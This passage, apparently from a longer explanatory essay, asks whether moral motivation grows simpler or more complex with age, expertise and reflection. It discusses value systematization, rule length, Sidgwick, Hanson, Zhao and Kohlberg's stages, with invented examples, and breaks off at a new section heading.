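# Whether moral motivation grows simpler or more complex across human development and expertise

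## What it means for moral motivation to be simple or complex

Moral motivation is whatever moves a person to do what they judge right. Psychologists and philosophers have long asked whether people come to act on a few general values or on many finely adjusted ones as they grow up, gain experience and reflect. Descriptions of development seem to support both views. Forbes, Kaufman and Killen (2024), in *Development of Moral Cognition*, write that the mental processes behind moral judgement "grow in complexity" as children deal with other people. Knafo-Noam and colleagues (2024), in *The Development of Values in Middle Childhood*, propose that children's values mature by becoming more abstract, consistent and stable, which sounds more like simplification.

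An invented case shows why the question has no obvious answer. Mara sees a stranger drop a banknote in the street. At 8 she says that keeping it would be wrong because it is stealing, and she says so about every version of the story. At 14 she wants details. She would run after an old man who had just been counting his change, keep the note if the owner had already driven off, and feel entitled to it if the owner had shoved her friend a minute earlier. At 30 she says once more that she would hand it back, because the money belongs to someone who would want it. She applies the same thought to a misdelivered parcel and to a shop's mistake in her favour. (Psychologists working in domain theory, which sorts social knowledge into moral, conventional and personal kinds, have interviewed real children about dropped money.)

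An observer who looked only at Mara's verdicts might say that she grew more complicated and then returned to where she started. Another, who listened to her reasons, might answer that her rule at 30 applies to far more situations than her rule at 8 and depends on what the owner wants, which she never mentioned as a child. Neither observer yet knows what would motivate her to pick up the note and run after the stranger.

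### Judgement, motivation and behaviour

A moral judgement is a verdict about what is right or wrong, together with the reasons a person offers for it. Moral motivation is what moves the person to act on the verdict, and moral behaviour is what the person then does. Mara at 8 may judge that keeping the note is wrong and return it because her mother is watching. At 14 she may reach the same verdict about a note and keep it anyway. Her verdict could also stay the same for twenty-two years while her motive slowly changed from fear of a scolding to concern for the owner, and a researcher who recorded only her verdicts would miss that change.

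Moral reasoning only weakly predicts moral behaviour. *Phronesis and the knowledge-action gap in moral psychology and moral education* (Darnell, Gulliford and colleagues, 2019) cites the psychologist Augusto Blasi's finding that moral reasoning accounts for only about 10% of the variance in moral behaviour, a correlation of roughly 0.3. This does not prove that motivation explains the rest, since circumstances and crude measurement also weaken the link, but it does mean that we cannot infer people's motives directly from their reasoning.

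Motives and judgements also look different when researchers ask about them separately. By the age of 3 or 4, children typically say that hitting would be wrong even if there were no rule against it or adults allowed it, as Dahl and Srinivasan report in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science entry *Moral Development* (2026). Sengsavang, Willemsen and Krettenauer (2015) argue in *Why be moral?* that a child's justification of a rule is not valid evidence of the child's own motive, because it concerns what people in general should do. Young children who judge hitting to be wrong may therefore refrain from it for reasons other than concern for the victim. The researchers interviewed 195 Canadian children aged 4 to 12 using pairs of puppets, each pair differing on one topic, such as whether they liked being kind. The child chose a puppet from each pair, and for ten of the topics the interviewer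 asked why the child would want to act that way.

On the five questions about helping, sharing and caring, the children mostly mentioned other people's needs and feelings. On the five about hurting and stealing, they mentioned harm to themselves (on an average of 1.37 of the five questions), the needs of others (1.26) and plain rules (1.06) about equally often. So children may avoid hitting partly because the other child could hit them, even if they can see that hitting is wrong whatever adults say. These are only the motives that children can put into words. Sengsavang and colleagues distinguish them from implicit motives, which form earlier and tend to show in spontaneous behaviour.

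Most of the developmental evidence nevertheless concerns judgement, in good part because judgement is convenient to study. Researchers who work with children usually tell them short stories and ask for a decision and a reason, as Forbes and colleagues describe. Older participants can take the Defining Issues Test, a multiple-choice questionnaire in which they rate and rank considerations bearing on a moral dilemma. A contributor to *Why Use the Four Component Model to Examine Moral Character Development*, a discussion from NASPA, an American association of student-affairs staff, attributes the dominance of reasoning research to this test, which is fairly easy to use and has appeared in thousands of studies.

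There are also principled reasons to study moral reasoning rather than motivation. According to the textbook chapter *Moral Judgment*, some psychologists believe that the reasoning behind an act is critical to whether the act counts as moral. Lawrence Kohlberg, the American psychologist whose interview about moral dilemmas shaped the field, thought that moral judgement itself motivates people to act. Darnell and colleagues quote his maxim that "he who knows the good chooses the good". Anyone who accepts it has little reason to measure motivation separately.

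Both Kohlberg's interview and the Defining Issues Test use dilemmas in which moral principles conflict, and *Individual Differences in Moral Development* points out that children rarely face such conflicts. A child may therefore give a simple answer about a stranger's dilemma but have quite complex motives in the playground, so these measures could make children's moral motivation look simpler than it is.

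### Four things to count

"Complex" can refer to at least four quantities, and a person may rise on one while falling on another.

The *number of basic values* is how many things a person wants as ends in themselves. It bears most directly on motivation and is probably the hardest to measure. The best-known list comes from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, who identified ten values that he took to be universal: conformity, tradition, benevolence, universalism, self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power and security. A questionnaire built on such a list asks everyone about the same ten values, so it cannot show whether a respondent has three basic values or thirty. A high rating for achievement also does not show whether a student wants achievement itself or wants to please her parents.

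*Rule length* is the length of the shortest statement, exceptions included, that reproduces a person's moral judgements. Mara's rule fits into one short sentence at age 8, but at 14 it would need a paragraph, unless someone found a pattern in her exceptions.

*Considerations per judgement* is the number of features of a case that affect the verdict, which may be fewer than the number a person mentions. Researchers identify these features by changing one at a time. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Morality* entry describes studies that independently vary whether a character means to cause harm and whether anyone gets hurt. If the verdict shifts when only the intention changes, intention is one of the considerations.

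*Context variation* is how much the importance a person gives a value differs between family, work or school, and community. Daniel, Schiefer and colleagues (2012), in *Value Differentiation in Adolescence*, measured it in 3,497 adolescents in Israel and Germany. Each adolescent rated the importance of the same twelve items, such as being creative, once as a family member, once as a student and once as an Israeli or German. The items measured four of Schwartz's values (achievement, benevolence, conformity and self-direction). After correcting for a tendency to rate everything high or low, the researchers took the standard deviation of each value's importance across the three settings and averaged the four results. An adolescent who prizes obedience at home and independence at school scores high, and one who gives the values the same relative importance in all three settings scores zero.

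Moral motivation can be simple by one of these measures and complex by another. Someone who cares only about human welfare has a single basic value and a short rule, yet may need dozens of facts to reach a verdict, because so many things affect how people fare. Someone else may hold five basic values but consult only one at a time, such as loyalty at home and fairness at work. This second person has more values but weighs fewer considerations per judgement, and the value they consult varies greatly with context.

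Rule length and considerations per judgement measure people's verdicts, and two people with identical verdicts can have quite different motives. Context variation and the number of basic values concern what people care about, although researchers learn about both mainly from what people report.

### Differentiation and integration

Developmental psychologists often describe growth using two terms that apply to all four measures. *Differentiation* means telling apart things once treated alike, and *integration* means relating them to one another within a single structure. A small child may treat every case of taking someone else's thing as the same offence. Later the child separates borrowing, finding and stealing, and later still sees that all three depend on whether the owner agrees.

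Differentiation can happen without integration. Daniel and colleagues list three ways an adolescent can respond when family and school teach conflicting values: adopt one set and drop the other, combine both into one coherent set that applies everywhere, or keep the two sets separate and switch between them. With the third response, the weight the adolescent gives each value varies greatly between settings. They call their measure of this variation "value differentiation", which is an awkward name here because a person can distinguish many values finely and still give each the same weight in every setting.

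A person's judgements can change without any change in the structure of their values. Dahl and Srinivasan name three sources of moral change across the lifespan: new concerns, a growing ability to coordinate competing considerations, and new knowledge. A new concern adds a part to the structure and coordination relates the parts, but new knowledge may do neither. A teenager who learns about the structural causes of inequality may begin to support redistribution because of a belief in fairness she has held since she was six. Her judgements now depend on more facts, but her basic values may not have changed.

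A structure can therefore gain parts and become easier to state at the same time. The idea of a shortest statement makes this precise.

### Measuring the length of a rule

In *Minimization of Boolean complexity in human concept learning*, the psychologist Jacob Feldman (2000) used this kind of measure to explain why some categories are harder to learn than others. He showed people drawings of imaginary amoebas that differed in three or four yes/no features, such as the size and shading of their nuclei, and asked them to learn which ones belonged to a new species. Across 41 logical types of category, people did worse when the shortest formula for the category was longer. The length of that formula, together with whether the species included a minority or a majority of the drawings, explained about half of the variance in performance.

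Feldman's categories also differed greatly in how far they could be compressed. For those with three features and four members, listing the members always takes twelve terms, while the shortest equivalent formula takes one term for the easiest type and ten for the hardest. *Categorization Under Complexity* (Fass and Feldman, 2002) extended the approach to a wide range of regular and highly irregular categories, and description length again accounted well for how well people learned them. These experiments offer a well-defined way to measure complexity by counting terms, but they leave open whether children learn right and wrong in the same way.

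Suppose a moral case has only four yes/no features: whether someone intended harm, whether harm occurred, whether the victim consented, and whether an adult was present. These features give 16 possible cases. The unit of length is the bit, the answer to one yes/no question. Picking one of the four features takes 2 bits, and saying whether it must be present or absent takes 1 more, for a total of 3. Picking one of the 16 cases takes 4 bits. Connecting words such as "and" add no bits.

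A young child's rule might be "wrong if harm occurred", which takes 3 bits and makes eight of the 16 cases wrong. The adults around the child follow the pattern "wrong if intended and not consented to", which takes 6 bits and makes four cases wrong. Child and adults disagree about eight cases. Only the child condemns the six in which harm occurred by accident or with the victim's consent, and only the adults condemn the two in which someone tried to harm an unwilling victim and failed.

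A learner who notices these disagreements one at a time might keep the childhood rule and memorise each case in which it gives the wrong answer. Eight exceptions at 4 bits each take 32 bits, and the rule takes another 3, for a total of 35 bits.

| Person | What the person holds in mind | Length | Features that affect the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young child | Wrong if harm occurred | 3 bits | 1 |
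| Learner | The child's rule plus eight memorised exceptions | 35 bits | 2 |
| Adult | Wrong if intended and not consented to | 6 bits | 2 |

Rule length rises from 3 bits in the child to 35 in the learner, then falls to 6 in the adult, while the number of considerations per judgement rises from one to two between child and learner and stays there. A researcher would therefore report a large increase in complexity from child to learner but a large decrease from learner to adult. Comparing the child with the adult shows a modest increase on both measures. The step from child to learner is differentiation, since the learner separates accidents from attacks. The step from learner to adult is integration, since the adult has two general conditions where the learner had one, and a rule that is 29 bits shorter.

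The middle figure, 35 bits, is the length of the shortest statement available to someone who still builds on the childhood rule and has not seen what the exceptions have in common. The learner's verdicts match the adult's in all 16 cases, so an observer who knew the adult rule could state them in 6 bits. Even memorising the verdicts could take fewer than 35 bits, since the adults condemn only four cases and a bare list of those would take 16. Keeping the old rule therefore adds 19 bits. A person who has memorised every exception gives the same verdicts as one who has grasped the principle. Testing unfamiliar cases can reveal the difference, because a learner who has memorised only some of the exceptions will fall back on the childhood rule whenever a new one comes up.

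All of these numbers are invented, and they depend on the features chosen. Removing the presence of an adult, which affects nobody's verdict, cuts the learner's total from 35 bits to about 15 but the adult's only from 6 to about 5. Adding a single term for deliberately harming an unwilling person makes the adult rule almost as short as the child's. If the list leaves out consent, the adult seems to condemn and excuse identical acts. So any claim that someone's morality has become simpler is partly a claim about which concepts that person already has.

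### Four answers

There are four competing views on the direction of moral growth. On the compression view, reflection replaces many values with fewer, more general ones. Richard Ngo describes this process in *Value systematization* as coming to represent earlier values as special cases of simpler, broader ones. Kohlberg held that growth reorganises moral thinking in a sequence of stages, and that people at the highest stage judge rules by principles anyone could accept. Domain theorists reply that children have moral, conventional and personal concerns from early on, and mature by learning to coordinate them when they conflict. Particularist philosophers doubt that mature judgement follows principles at all, because they think a feature that counts against an act in one case may count for it in another.

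## The view that reflection compresses values

People who think about their values sometimes find that several of them are cases of a single broader value. A teenager may object to litter, to whaling and to the felling of an old wood, each for its own reason, and then realise that she objects to people damaging nature. From then on she has opinions about things she had never considered, such as a new runway. Richard Ngo, who writes about the risks of AI, gives environmentalism as one example of this general process in his 2023 post *Value systematization*. The post is mainly about how training might simplify an AI's values, but Ngo introduces the idea with human examples.

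Ngo uses "values" to mean basic values, such as freedom or love. Goals are outcomes that put values into practice, such as finding a good partner. Strategies are ways of reaching goals, and people usually drop them once they stop being useful. Ngo doubts that motives divide cleanly into ends and means, and uses "goals" for those that aren't clearly either.

### The analogy with science

Physicists who accepted general relativity kept Newton's mechanics as a special case of a broader theory. Ngo thinks much of the history of science follows this pattern, as when evolutionary theory turned most of what people knew about animal behaviour into examples of traits that increase fitness. The same thing happens on a small scale when a friend's odd behaviour suddenly makes sense because we discover a hidden motive. Each time, a few general beliefs replace many particular ones and also apply to new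 cases.

A scientist has to trade simplicity against fit with the data. Values have no data in that sense, and in Ngo's account simplicity competes instead with conservatism, the wish to keep one's existing values and goals. How far someone simplifies depends on the balance between the two. Utilitarians, who hold that the right act is the one that produces the most welfare, simplify a great deal. Ngo writes that they start with much the same moral intuitions as everyone else and come to care mainly about welfare, which covers many of those intuitions and gives clear answers where the old ones did not. Because utilitarians must also accept some conclusions that most people find repugnant, the theory attracts people who care far more about simplicity than about conservatism.

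Reflection can also compress values with less loss. Someone who cares about herself and the people around her may come to care about many more people. A child who loves winning games may grow into an adult who wants large achievements. The first change shows that a value can become broader and simpler at the same time, since "help anyone who is suffering" is a shorter rule than "help anyone who is suffering, if they are family or live nearby".

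Ngo concedes that it is unclear how much simpler a utilitarian is overall, since acting on a single value may require knowing a great many facts. He also thinks the simplicity of a value, like the length of a rule, depends on the concepts someone already has. "Doing what God wants" is a short phrase, but it would be a bizarre thing for an atheist to value.

Values can also become narrower, which Ngo calls value concretization. A person who began by wanting to do good in general may end up caring mostly about one cause, and one who valued friendship, mostly about a few particular friends. Narrowing can also follow when a person groups several values under a broader one. Suppose five of a person's six values turn out to be forms of concern for welfare, and the sixth is family honour. The person then needs a separate principle just for family honour, and could simplify their values considerably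 by dropping it.

The account is harder to test because it allows for both processes. If broader values count as systematization and narrower ones as concretization, no change in breadth can be evidence against it. The claim that values become *simpler* is easier to check, but some of Ngo's examples fit it poorly. For instance, a list of three friends is longer than the word "friendship".

Ngo warns against generalising from human morality, because he thinks people have a stronger urge to systematise morality than anything else. Hardly anyone tries to derive their tastes in food from a single principle. A commenter in the discussion *Morality seems like the domain where humans have the strongest instinct* suspects that even the moral urge belongs mainly to educated Westerners, who picked up the habit from science. The commenter quotes the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, who told people from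 twelve groups stories about harmless but offensive acts, including one about a man who has sex with a dead chicken and then eats it. Students at the University of Pennsylvania were the only group in which a majority, 73%, would tolerate the act. They readily explained that nobody was getting hurt. Working-class adults a few blocks away often found it strange that anyone needed a reason why it was wrong. If the commenter is right, reflection simplifies values mostly in people whose schooling has taught them to look for general principles.

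### When rules conflict

An older argument for compression does not depend on a taste for simplicity. In *Methods of Ethics*, Henry Sidgwick (1907) asked whether any rule of what he called the morality of common sense, such as keeping promises, telling the truth or showing gratitude, could serve as an axiom. An axiom would have to be precise, self-evident, consistent with other truths and accepted by experts. He concluded that none of the rules met this standard, although they work well enough as practical guidance.

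The rules of common-sense morality fall short mainly because they are vague and because they conflict. Sidgwick thought these were almost the same problem, since people rarely notice that a rule is vague until it clashes with another. In either case, he observed, they tend to decide by asking what would make people happier. In his view, utility is "naturally called in as arbiter", so people who rely on common sense are already utilitarians without knowing it.

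This would also explain why the same virtue matters more in some settings than in others. Sidgwick noted that we value candour in most people but hardly expect a diplomat to reveal secrets or a shopkeeper to point out the defects in his goods. A researcher who measured how much weight people give honesty would find that it varies widely from role to role. On Sidgwick's account, a single concern for happiness produces all of those weights.

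Sidgwick concluded that utilitarianism is "the adult and not the germinal form of Morality". He was describing the moral codes of whole societies, not how individuals grow up, and his evidence was his own reading of history. He also gave widening sympathy at least as much credit as better reasoning. He thought people in earlier times often saw that their conduct hurt others and did not much care.

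His argument also allows a less drastic result. Someone might keep promises for their own sake, show gratitude for its own sake, and consider happiness only when the two conflict. Happiness would then settle conflicts between the other values, and the person would have three basic values instead of two. To conclude that happiness is the single supreme value, we need some reason to think that the other values were never basic.

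### Fitting a simple curve to noisy intuitions

In *Minimal Morality*, the economist Robin Hanson argues that we should fit our moral intuitions with a very simple principle because he thinks they are very noisy. He compares moral principles to curves and intuitions about particular cases to the measurements that scientists fit them to. Scientists choose a simpler curve when they expect more noise. Hanson infers that moral intuitions are noisy because they shift with the wording of a question and differ between individuals and cultures.

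When we fit a curve with *k* adjustable numbers to *n* measurements whose noise has variance *σ²*, a standard statistical result is that the noise adds about *kσ²/n* to the average squared error of the curve's predictions. A flexible curve has a larger *k* and so picks up more noise than a simple one, but a simple curve may miss part of the true pattern. In the invented figures below, a simple moral rule has 2 adjustable numbers and misses the true pattern by 0.10 however much data there is, while a complex rule has 20 and can match the pattern exactly.

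| Judgements | Noise variance | Error of simple rule | Error of complex rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0.02 + 0.10 = 0.12 | 0.20 |
| 100 | 0.25 | 0.005 + 0.10 = 0.105 | 0.05 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.002 + 0.10 = 0.102 | 0.02 |

The simple rule does better in the top row, where the judgements are noisy and few. The complex rule does better if the judgements become more reliable or if there are ten times as many. People make a great many moral judgements over a lifetime, so noise alone does not justify a simple morality. However, the formula assumes that errors are independent. If everyone in a culture makes the same mistake, collecting more judgements will not remove it, but a simple rule fitted to those judgements may well contain the mistake too.

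Hanson made the argument more cautiously in *Why Health Is Not Special* (2002), which challenges the widespread feeling that health policy should not follow the rules used in other areas. He writes that expecting more error should make us prefer principles that depend less on context, and that this "might, but need not" lead all the way to something like utilitarianism. The philosopher Nicholas Beckstead has also applied curve fitting to ethics, as *A summary of Nicholas Beckstead's writing on Bayesian ethics* explains.

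In *Minimal Morality*, Hanson settles on the principle that it is usually good for people to get what they want. He starts from trivial cases, such as picking up a pencil you have dropped, and argues that familiar rules mostly follow from the principle. Lying is usually wrong, for example, because liars tend to gain less than the people who believe them lose. If onlookers disapprove of something harmless, he counts their disapproval as another want. One reader objected that picking up a pencil is not a moral matter, so our intuitions about it are poor evidence for a moral principle. Counting disapproval as a want also makes the principle fit almost any intuition, which weakens the claim that it fits many of them.

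In *Can Moral Anti-Realists Theorize?*, the philosopher Michael Zhao asks why a simple moral theory should be more likely to be true. He answers by comparing how many possibilities each kind of theory leaves open. Suppose there are ten kinds of act, such as injuring someone or breaking a promise, and a pluralist thinks that each is right or wrong independently of the others. That allows 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible moralities, only one of which matches the facts. Suppose a rival thinks that a single feature makes acts wrong and has five candidates for it, one of which gives the right answer for all ten kinds. If we treat the possibilities within each theory as equally likely, the facts had a 1 in 5 chance on the rival's theory and a 1 in 1,024 chance on the pluralist's, so the evidence favours the single feature by about 205 to 1. A pluralist can reply that the possibilities are not equally likely,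 because injuring people was never as likely to be right as wrong.

Zhao does not think this settles the matter even for people who believe in moral facts. They must also decide how likely a simple morality was to begin with, and how far to trust their judgements about particular cases. W. D. Ross, who trusted his, defended a list of separate duties and warned against "hastily reached simplicity". If there are no moral facts, there is no moral truth whose probability could be estimated, and Zhao suspects there may then be no good reason to sacrifice intuitions for a simpler theory. The analogy with science is weak here, because a physicist who prefers a simple law hopes it is true of the world, and it is not obvious what someone who prefers a simple value is hoping for.

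### Why care about W?

A commenter under Ngo's post turned this worry into the main objection to his account. Suppose you care about X, Y and Z for their own sake, and you discover a simpler value, W, that generates all three. "You care about X, Y, Z, not about W," the commenter writes, so the discovery gives you no reason to change what you want. You might use W as a shortcut when you have to decide quickly, but you would occasionally check that it still led to X, Y and Z. You would replace them with W only if you had a separate desire for simplicity that outweighed everything else you care about.

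The commenter has another explanation for why people's values seem to broaden. Someone who loves Alice and Bob may find it useful to think about larger groups, and may work to improve the whole economy because that helps Alice and Bob. A perfect reasoner would always remember that the economy was only a means, but people forget, and "I like Bob and Alice" gradually becomes "I like people". Values also become simpler on this account, but through forgetting rather than reflection.

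Ngo agrees that forgetting probably plays a part, but he thinks it matters more that unsystematized values are underdefined. If two of your rules conflict, you have no procedure for deciding between them, and you may not be sure what counts as lying. He also doubts that X, Y and Z survive unchanged once you have found W. Before Darwin, people could see that animals suited their surroundings, but their idea of fitness was mixed up with theology, and Darwin's theory changed that idea. Similarly, Ngo argues that people who acquire a political identity often come to feel differently about friends on the other side.

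The commenter replied that people choose anyway. Even deontologists, who think that rules such as "don't kill" bind us whatever the consequences, hesitate when two rules conflict, then decide which matters more and act. The commenter concluded that we can describe them as adding up the strengths of their values and picking the option with the highest total. Ngo rejected this description. A deontologist may say that it is right to pull a lever to divert a runaway trolley from five people towards one, that it is wrong to push someone into its path to save the five, and that using a lever is morally no different from using your hands. It is hard to see what fixed set of strengths would produce all three answers, and working out which one to give up is already a form of systematizing.

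Zhao and Ngo each have a point. Ordinary people form most moral judgements quickly and without effort, as Zhao notes, and are seldom stuck in the way Ngo's argument might suggest. But deadlocks do occur, and Zhao gives the example of Jean-Paul Sartre's student, who felt equally bound to join the French resistance and to stay at home with his mother. He would have ended up doing one or the other, but his choice would not have shown that his values favoured it.

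Sidgwick wrote that if utilitarianism agreed with common sense in every case, adopting it would be "a matter of complete indifference". Likewise, W is worth adopting only if it sometimes gives an answer that X, Y and Z do not. If they gave no answer, adopting W gains one and loses nothing, but if they gave a different answer, anyone who still cares about them loses something by switching.

### A test: honesty and kindness

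Suppose Mara, who at 30 would hand back the stranger's banknote, has a friend, Jonas, who has spent four years writing a novel. He asks what she thought of it. She found it dull, apart from an excellent last chapter. She cares about both honesty and kindness for their own sake.

If Jonas asks over the phone, honesty feels stronger to Mara and she tells him the truth. If he asks in person, she sees how anxious he looks and says she loved it. As the commenter would expect, she has no trouble choosing either time. But the book is the same, and the truth would do him the same good or harm. If Mara noticed that she would give opposite answers, she might not be able to say which was right, and this is the gap Ngo has in mind. The inconsistency may not bother her, and someone who does not mind it can carry on like this for life.

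She could also praise the last chapter and let Jonas assume that she liked the rest. It is unclear whether that would be a lie. Sidgwick found that common sense does not settle whether we are responsible only for the beliefs our words directly produce, or also for what people immediately infer from them. So honesty can be underdefined even before it conflicts with kindness.

Mara might fix the problem by adding exceptions. A commenter on Ngo's post suggests that a person can settle a conflict between two rules by deciding which takes priority in that kind of situation, much as chess players learn exceptions to their early principles. Mara could decide that honesty should come first while Jonas can still revise the book, and kindness once it is in the shops. Her answers would then be consistent, but she would still have two basic values and a longer rule. Ngo's argument from underdefined values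 therefore shows why people might want to change their values, but not why the result should be simpler.

To compress her values, Mara has to ask why publication matters. She realises that criticism helps Jonas before the book is out but only hurts him afterwards. Perhaps, she thinks, honesty and kindness were both ways of doing what is best for him. This one principle replaces her two rules and their growing list of exceptions. It explains the exception she had already made and also covers a case that the exception gets wrong. If the book is out but Jonas is planning a sequel in the same style, she should still give him her criticism.

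Now suppose Jonas is dying. He will never write again or find out what Mara really thought, and a lie would please him. If all that matters is what is best for him, and that means how he feels, Mara should lie without hesitation. Ngo describes someone who used to value honesty in itself, becomes a utilitarian, and starts lying whenever it is useful. If Mara hesitates, she evidently still cares about honesty, and the new principle was only a tool. She could avoid the choice by saying that it is bad for Jonas to believe something false, whether or not he ever finds out. But then "best for him" includes honesty as well as how he feels, so her single value contains two.

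### A simple theory over unchanged motives

People who call themselves utilitarians may be more like the hesitant Mara than their theory suggests. According to a 2014 essay on the economics site Econlib, most hard-line utilitarians find the standard counterexamples to their theory very persuasive. They believe they ought to push a man in front of a trolley to save five others, but the opposite intuition "refuses to shut up". The essay quotes the economist Scott Sumner, who explains such intuitions as illogical products of evolution. That may be a good reason for utilitarians to overrule these intuitions, but those who do so still have them.

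The essay offers an impression of utilitarians, not a survey, but Haidt's Pennsylvania students showed a similar split. They were as likely as anyone else to say that witnessing the offensive acts would bother them. Unlike the other groups, they often set their disgust aside and allowed the acts anyway. Their verdicts followed a simple rule about harm, though their feelings were apparently no simpler than other people's.

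A theory can summarise someone's verdicts without having motivated them. Adam Smith accepted that the qualities we approve of are the useful ones, Sidgwick notes, but denied that we approve of them mainly because they are useful. Adopting a theory could still change motivation slowly, as when a convert to utilitarianism feels the old reluctance for years and then gradually loses it. But a short moral theory is weak evidence of simple moral motivation, and most of the examples offered in favour of compression are theories.

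### Predictions for age, expertise and reflection

The compression view predicts only a loose connection between age and simpler values. Older people have had more time to run into conflicts between their values, so on average they should have fewer and broader ones. But people who dislike changing their values may hardly simplify them, and concretization could leave others devoted to a few people and projects. Two people of the same age should differ considerably if one has often had to justify difficult choices and the other has not.

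If reflection compresses values, the rule needed to reproduce a person's judgements should get shorter as they gain expertise. An experienced member of a hospital ethics committee should be able to apply the same few principles to unfamiliar cases as to familiar ones, whereas a newcomer would need to add exceptions. The expert may still consider as many facts about the patient as the newcomer does. It would count against the view if people kept adding exceptions as they gained experience, with no principle behind them.

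The view's firmest predictions concern reflection. When people think carefully about a conflict between two values, they should tend to look for a principle that explains both, and give up some earlier verdicts to keep it. If Hanson is right, this should happen most in people who have learned to distrust their intuitions. Their motives should eventually change too. Someone whose concern for other people's happiness had replaced honesty and kindness as motives would feel no reluctance about telling a dying friend that his dull novel was wonderful.

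## Kohlberg's view that growth reorganises morality under general principles

Lawrence Kohlberg also thought that moral growth leads towards general principles, but he thought people get there by rebuilding their moral thinking several times between childhood and adulthood, not by trimming a list of values. In his account, each new version takes in more points of view than the last. He developed the theory in the 1950s by presenting moral dilemmas to 72 boys from middle- and lower-class families in Chicago, aged 10, 13 and 16. Crain (1985), in *Kohlberg's Stages of Moral Development*, explains that Kohlberg was more interested in the boys' reasons than in whether they answered yes or no.

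### The Heinz dilemma

In the most famous dilemma, a woman is dying of cancer, and a druggist in her town has discovered a drug that might save her. He charges $2,000 for a small dose, ten times what it cost him. Her husband, Heinz, can borrow only about $1,000. The druggist refuses to lower the price or let him pay the rest later, so Heinz breaks into the shop and steals the drug. Should he have stolen it?

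Kohlberg sorted the answers into six stages, two at each of three levels. He called the first level preconventional because these children do not yet speak as members of a society. At Stage 1 they think of morality as a fixed set of rules that powerful adults hand down. They usually say Heinz was wrong because stealing is against the law, and when asked why that matters, they say he will go to jail. Elliot Turiel later objected that young children already separate moral rules from conventions. At Stage 2 children notice that Heinz and the druggist see things differently and that each has his own interests. They no longer take punishment as proof that an act was wrong, but they still see it as a risk. One boy said that Heinz might need his wife to look after their children, but that he might also get more years in prison than he could stand.

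At the conventional level, people speak as members of a family or a society. Those at Stage 3, who are usually entering their teens, still see that Heinz and the druggist want different things, but they judge those wants as loving or greedy. Don, aged 13, blamed the druggist for overcharging and letting someone die, and thought that anyone who loved his wife would have done what Heinz did. People at Stage 4 can still see that Heinz meant well, but they also think there would be chaos if everyone broke the law whenever they had a good reason.

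People at the postconventional level judge their society's rules by standards that any society ought to meet. At Stage 5 these standards are basic rights and democratic ways of changing bad laws. One young man said that Heinz should save even a stranger, because life matters more than property. He added that the judge should uphold the law but punish Heinz lightly. He thus kept Stage 4's respect for law but ranked it below the right to life. At Stage 6 people judge even democratic decisions by universal principles of justice, since a majority can vote for a law that harms a minority.

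People at Stages 1 and 4 usually agree that Heinz should not have stolen the drug, but for quite different reasons, like Mara at 8 and at 30.

### Keeping the old insights

Kohlberg described this pattern as hierarchical integration. People keep what they understood at earlier stages but place it within a wider framework. If he was right, they should still understand arguments from earlier stages but find them inadequate. The psychologist James Rest tested this by presenting adolescents with arguments from different stages. They understood arguments from below their own stage but disliked them. They preferred the highest-stage argument they heard, even if they did not fully understand it.

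Boom, Brugman and van der Heijden (2001), in *Hierarchical Structure of Moral Stages Assessed by a Sorting Task*, asked 553 Dutch university students and 196 Russian high school students to sort typical statements from each of Kohlberg's stages by moral sophistication. Both groups' order matched Kohlberg's, which supports the hierarchy, although the students may have learned at school which arguments sound sophisticated.

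Kohlberg thought that people move up a stage when they meet an objection they cannot answer. Crain imagines a man who says that everyone must obey the law because society depends on it, and a woman who replies that Nazi Germany was well organised too. The man now has a reason to ask what makes a society good, which is a Stage 5 question. Kohlberg's student Moshe Blatt tried to produce such conflicts in class by leading sixth graders through 12 weekly discussions of moral dilemmas. More than half of the children moved up a full stage. Later attempts to repeat the experiment usually produced gains of a third of a stage or less, which were still larger than those of children who had no discussions. Ngo's account of value systematization also starts from conflict, but in it people resolve the conflict by finding a simpler value rather than the more comprehensive point of view that Kohlberg describes.

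A more comprehensive view can also be simpler to state. In *The Child as a Moral Philosopher*, Kohlberg (1968) traced how two boys' ideas about the value of human life changed as they grew up. At 10, Tommy wanted to save many unimportant people rather than one important person because together they would own more furniture. At 13, when discussing whether a doctor should kill a dying woman who asked for death to end her pain, he worried that her husband could not replace her as easily as a pet. At 16, he spoke of the special bond between a human being and a family. The other boy, Richard, said at 16 that life was sacred because it came from God. At 20, he based its value on the equal rights of all human beings, and at 24 he said a life has value "whether or not it is valued by a particular individual".

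At each step, the boys drop a condition they had placed on the value of a life. They first think it depends on what someone owns, then on how useful the person is, then on who loves them, then on God's authority, and finally on none of these. This is differentiation, because they learn to separate the value of life from things they once confused with it, and dropping the conditions also shortens the rule.

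### Reversibility

At Stage 6 a solution has to be reversible, which means that everyone in the conflict could accept it whichever position they occupied. This is stricter than applying the same rule to everyone. The druggist could accept a rule that lets all owners refuse to sell their goods, as long as he remained an owner. To pass the test, he would also have to accept that rule if he were the dying woman.

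| Position | If Heinz steals the drug | If he does not |
|---|---|---|
| Wife | May live | Dies |
| Heinz | May keep his wife but risks prison | Loses his wife |
| Druggist | Loses a dose priced at $2,000 | Keeps it |

Kohlberg made the test impartial by borrowing a device from the philosopher John Rawls, in which each person imagines choosing from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing which of the three they will be. Even the druggist would then put life before property, because he would not want to risk being the wife. Crain points out that the method works only if everyone also accepts that all three deserve equal respect.

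The answer is easy here because one person stands to lose far more than the others. Suppose instead that the druggist has five doses and six dying customers, one of whom needs all five doses while the others need one each. Someone who might be any of the six has a 5 in 6 chance of living if the doses go to the five, and a 1 in 6 chance if they go to the one. But someone who compares only the worst position under each plan has no reason to prefer either, because a person dies either way. Both people have considered every position but disagree about how to combine what they found, so reversibility alone is not a complete moral principle.

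The late version of Stage 6 includes more than reversibility. Boyd, in *The Character of Moral Development*, quotes an account in which a person at this stage has to coordinate two attitudes, justice and benevolence, to maintain respect for persons. Benevolence means wanting to promote other people's good, and justice means settling their competing claims fairly, so the two can conflict. Boyd agrees with the philosopher William Frankena that neither can be derived from the other. If so, the single phrase "respect for persons" covers two basic values, much as Mara's idea of what was best for Jonas included both honesty and how he felt.

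Both sides of the wider dispute can therefore cite Kohlberg's theory in support. Rule length should fall as people develop, because someone at Stage 6 can state their morality in a sentence. But applying that sentence means considering the perspective of everyone involved, so the number of considerations per judgement should rise. Boyd writes that principled people are consistent in the perspectives they consider and need not always reach the same answer. Kohlberg also expected people at higher stages to behave more consistently, since a person at Stage 3 goes by other people's changeable feelings and a person at Stage 4 by settled rules. This suggests that context variation should fall too.

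### Twenty years of interviews

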